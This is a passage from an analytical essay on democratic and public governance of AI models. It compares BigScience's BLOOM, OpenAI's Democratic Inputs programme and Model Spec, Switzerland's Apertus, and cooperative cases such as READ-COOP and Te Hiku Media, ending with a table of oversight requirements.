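The organised work ended with a workshop on 27 May 2022, and BLOOM came out that July. *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access* (2023) reports that members continued to collaborate, though less intensively. Some started new projects, including BigCode and BigLAM, but none became a governing body for BLOOM.

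BigScience's charter allowed that people might question even its permanent values, but no assembly remains to revise them. The licence still formally binds BLOOM's users, but to enforce it, someone would have to notice a breach and go to court, and BigScience left no staff or legal budget for that. BLOOM also soon faced competition from ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

### OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme

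Unlike BigScience, whose members built the model they governed, OpenAI paid outsiders to work out how the public might help govern its models. *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten $100,000 grants from the company's nonprofit for experiments with democratic ways to decide what rules AI should follow. *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that almost 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied and that a committee of staff and outside experts chose the winners.

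The ten teams produced a wide range of tools. Inclusive.AI let participants show how strongly they felt by spreading tokens across statements. Generative Social Choice developed a mathematical method for picking a few statements that represent the range of opinion. The Case Law team collected experts' judgements on specific scenarios, and Ubuntu-AI built a platform to pay African creatives who taught models about their designs. Collective Dialogues produced guidelines for chatbots on topics including vaccine information. Each guideline had over 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

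Two findings support continued oversight. Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Collective Dialogues found that an average of 85% of participants supported a clause saying the policy should be updated regularly as AI and people's understanding of it develop.

Some of the daily changes may have been chance. If two random samples of 1,000 people are about evenly divided on a question, the margin of error for the difference between them is

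1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5/1,000) ≈ 0.044

or 4.4 percentage points. A fall in support from 52% to 49% would therefore be poor evidence that anyone had changed their mind. A body that asks the same question several times can see whether a shift lasts, while a single survey can't.

A separate pilot came closer to giving the public a say over new versions. *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023) describes how OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans in June 2023 which risks from AI worried them most. The resulting list was meant to inform tests of models and the criteria for releasing them. OpenAI isn't known to have held back a model because of it.

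In January 2024, OpenAI said it would set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for feeding public input into its models, and would pilot the grant teams' prototypes. A year later, the repository where OpenAI (2023) had collected the teams' code had not changed in almost eleven months. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had been running pilot studies with about 1,000 people. In August 2025, it announced changes to its Model Spec, the rulebook for its models, in response to a survey.

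That was 27 months after the grants were announced, and OpenAI had by then gone from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The survey used rankings and rated criteria. OpenAI isn't known to have adopted any of the ten teams' tools for regular use. The programme may still have influenced the company less visibly, for instance by leading it to create the team that ran the survey.

OpenAI called the survey a "first iteration", but there is no sign of another round. Researchers returned to many of the participants for the CoVal dataset but did not ask them to revise the rules.

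OpenAI's staff still decide what goes into its Model Spec. According to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and people from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI says many changes have come from public feedback, but giving feedback does not entitle outsiders to a reply or a vote.

OpenAI also keeps changing the rulebook. The October 2026 version, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises its guidance around five values and, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), drops most of the rules on style. OpenAI may have good reasons for such a rewrite, but a change that the public prompted in 2025 can survive it only if OpenAI's staff decide to keep it.

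### Apertus

Apertus is more likely to last than BigScience was, because two public universities and a national supercomputing centre back it. EPFL says the team plans regular updates over the coming years, and *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that the next major version is due in 2027. Imanol Schlag at ETH Zurich and Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut at EPFL lead the project. Residents have no standing role in these arrangements. They last had a formal chance to comment when the team surveyed them about its charter.

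People had downloaded the model more than four million times by September 2026. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 adapted versions, and there are probably others. Download counts are a poor measure of use, since an organisation can download a model many times, or download it and never run it.

The best-documented uses are fairly specialised. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate administrative documents without sending them to a commercial provider. Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, uses it to prepare a daily newsletter and to search years of debates in the cantonal parliament. In these jobs, it matters a great deal who sees the data, but the charter's guidance on things such as weighing conflicting values will rarely be relevant.

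Some early users called Apertus "unusable". Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that works with the model, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at release. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tested Apertus in a service that answers residents' questions about the city. The agency found version 1.5 better than the original, but still behind commercial models at sticking to the available sources. It hasn't used Apertus in client projects. Artificialy, however, often prefers Apertus for translation, especially between Switzerland's national languages.

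Lavrovsky answers that the team never meant to compete with ChatGPT and built Apertus as a foundation for others to adapt. That aim is reasonable, but it limits what residents would gain from more control over the model. If most Swiss people take their personal questions to a foreign assistant, a vote on Apertus's charter won't affect the advice they get.

Weak performance could also put the project's funding at risk. Apertus uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources, and Ibrahim reports that Lavrovsky acknowledges some debate about this. A standing public body might make the project easier to defend by stating what residents want from the model, but it might also conclude that residents would prefer to use the computing time for something else.

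Apertus does best on information because its team publishes the code and training data, which lets outsiders check far more than they can with a commercial model. But residents get this information when everyone else does, after the release, and they cannot stop a version they dislike.

### Who pays, who controls and who decides the purpose

In their November 2026 article *Who Decides What Public Money Builds*, Cominassi and Bani argue that public funding is only the beginning of public AI. They ask who pays for a system, who controls it, and who decides what it is for, and illustrate each question with a different country.

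Cominassi and Bani use Spain as an example of what public money can build. The government announced the ALIA project in January 2025, and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained its open models on a public supercomputer. The models work in Spanish, Catalan, Valencian, Basque and Galician. Cominassi and Bani use the United States as an example of public funding without public control, and Italy to ask who should decide a system's purpose. They point out that taxpayers can fund a model that remains closed to inspection and follows the priorities of whoever builds it.

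Cominassi and Bani see the same gap in European policy. The European Union wants to mobilise €200 billion for AI and adopted measures in June 2026 to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. They think these steps secure Europe's capacity to build AI but don't settle what purposes it will serve. They want politicians to put these choices to voters before the 2027 elections in France and Italy.

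An election can change who pays, but it gives voters only imprecise control over a model, because they vote every few years on many subjects at once and a developer may release several versions in that time. Parliaments would be more useful if they set up and funded a standing body with legal powers, so that oversight could continue between elections.

It is also easy to overlook what the chatbot is for. Tamsey's council could have all five things required to oversee a chatbot that the island didn't need. The nurse who is wondering whether to work abroad might have preferred the government to spend the money on a carer for her father.

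### What a temporary process can leave behind

Some processes don't need to be permanent, because their results can outlast them. BigScience left behind a trained model, 1.6 terabytes of text in many languages, and at least 16 research papers. OpenAI's survey led to changes in a rulebook that applies to hundreds of millions of people's conversations, and the company published the responses for others to use. Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution led it to add a principle on disability rights for Claude 3.

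Temporary bodies also have some advantages over standing ones. Lobbyists can't spend years cultivating the members of a randomly selected assembly that meets for a weekend. Members of a permanent council may come to share the developer's views or lose interest. At READ-COOP, the share of members taking part in the annual meeting has fallen as membership has grown.

A jury's verdict lasts because courts enforce it. Taiwan's one-day assembly on online fraud had similar backing, since parliament passed a law that platforms have to obey whether or not the assembly meets again. No outside body protects a clause in a company's rulebook. A published dataset is safer because other people have copies, but it records what participants thought at the time, and no developer has to train on it. A temporary process therefore works best when the question won't change much and another institution will enforce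 the answer.

Older organisations offer little evidence on how long shared control lasts. The Collective Intelligence Project mentions the Associated Press, a news cooperative that American newspapers founded in the mid-nineteenth century and that still exists. Visa also began as a cooperative, owned by the banks that used its payment network, but switched to investor ownership before it went public in 2008. Under pressure from investors, the online marketplace Etsy gave up its plan to become a public-benefit corporation. These examples are hand-picked, so they can't show how often such arrangements survive, but Visa's history does show that an organisation can thrive after its members lose control of it.

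### The cases compared

Of the cases in the table, READ-COOP comes closest to meeting all five requirements. READ-COOP and Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster, have the strongest community control, but their tools don't give advice. The projects that train or run chatbots either gave participants power only briefly or never gave the wider public any.

| Case | Standing body | Right to information | Say over each new version | Independent money | Enforcement |
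|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience | Only until 2022 | Yes, for participants | Yes, for the one model they built | No; it relied on a computing grant and Hugging Face's staff | A licence, but no organisation to enforce it |
| OpenAI's public input | No, only a staff team | No right, though OpenAI publishes its rulebook and survey data | No | No; OpenAI pays | None |
| Apertus | No public body | No special right, but the code and training data are open | No | Public money for the model, but none set aside for public oversight | None for residents |
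| READ-COOP | Yes, the general meeting | Yes, through reports to members | Indirectly, through votes on policy | Mostly, from customers and members | Binding votes and private weights |
| Te Hiku Media | Yes, an organisation that five iwi (tribes) own | Yes, it holds the recordings | Yes, for the tools it builds | Partly; a government grant pays for much of the work | A licence, but only for recordings in its care |
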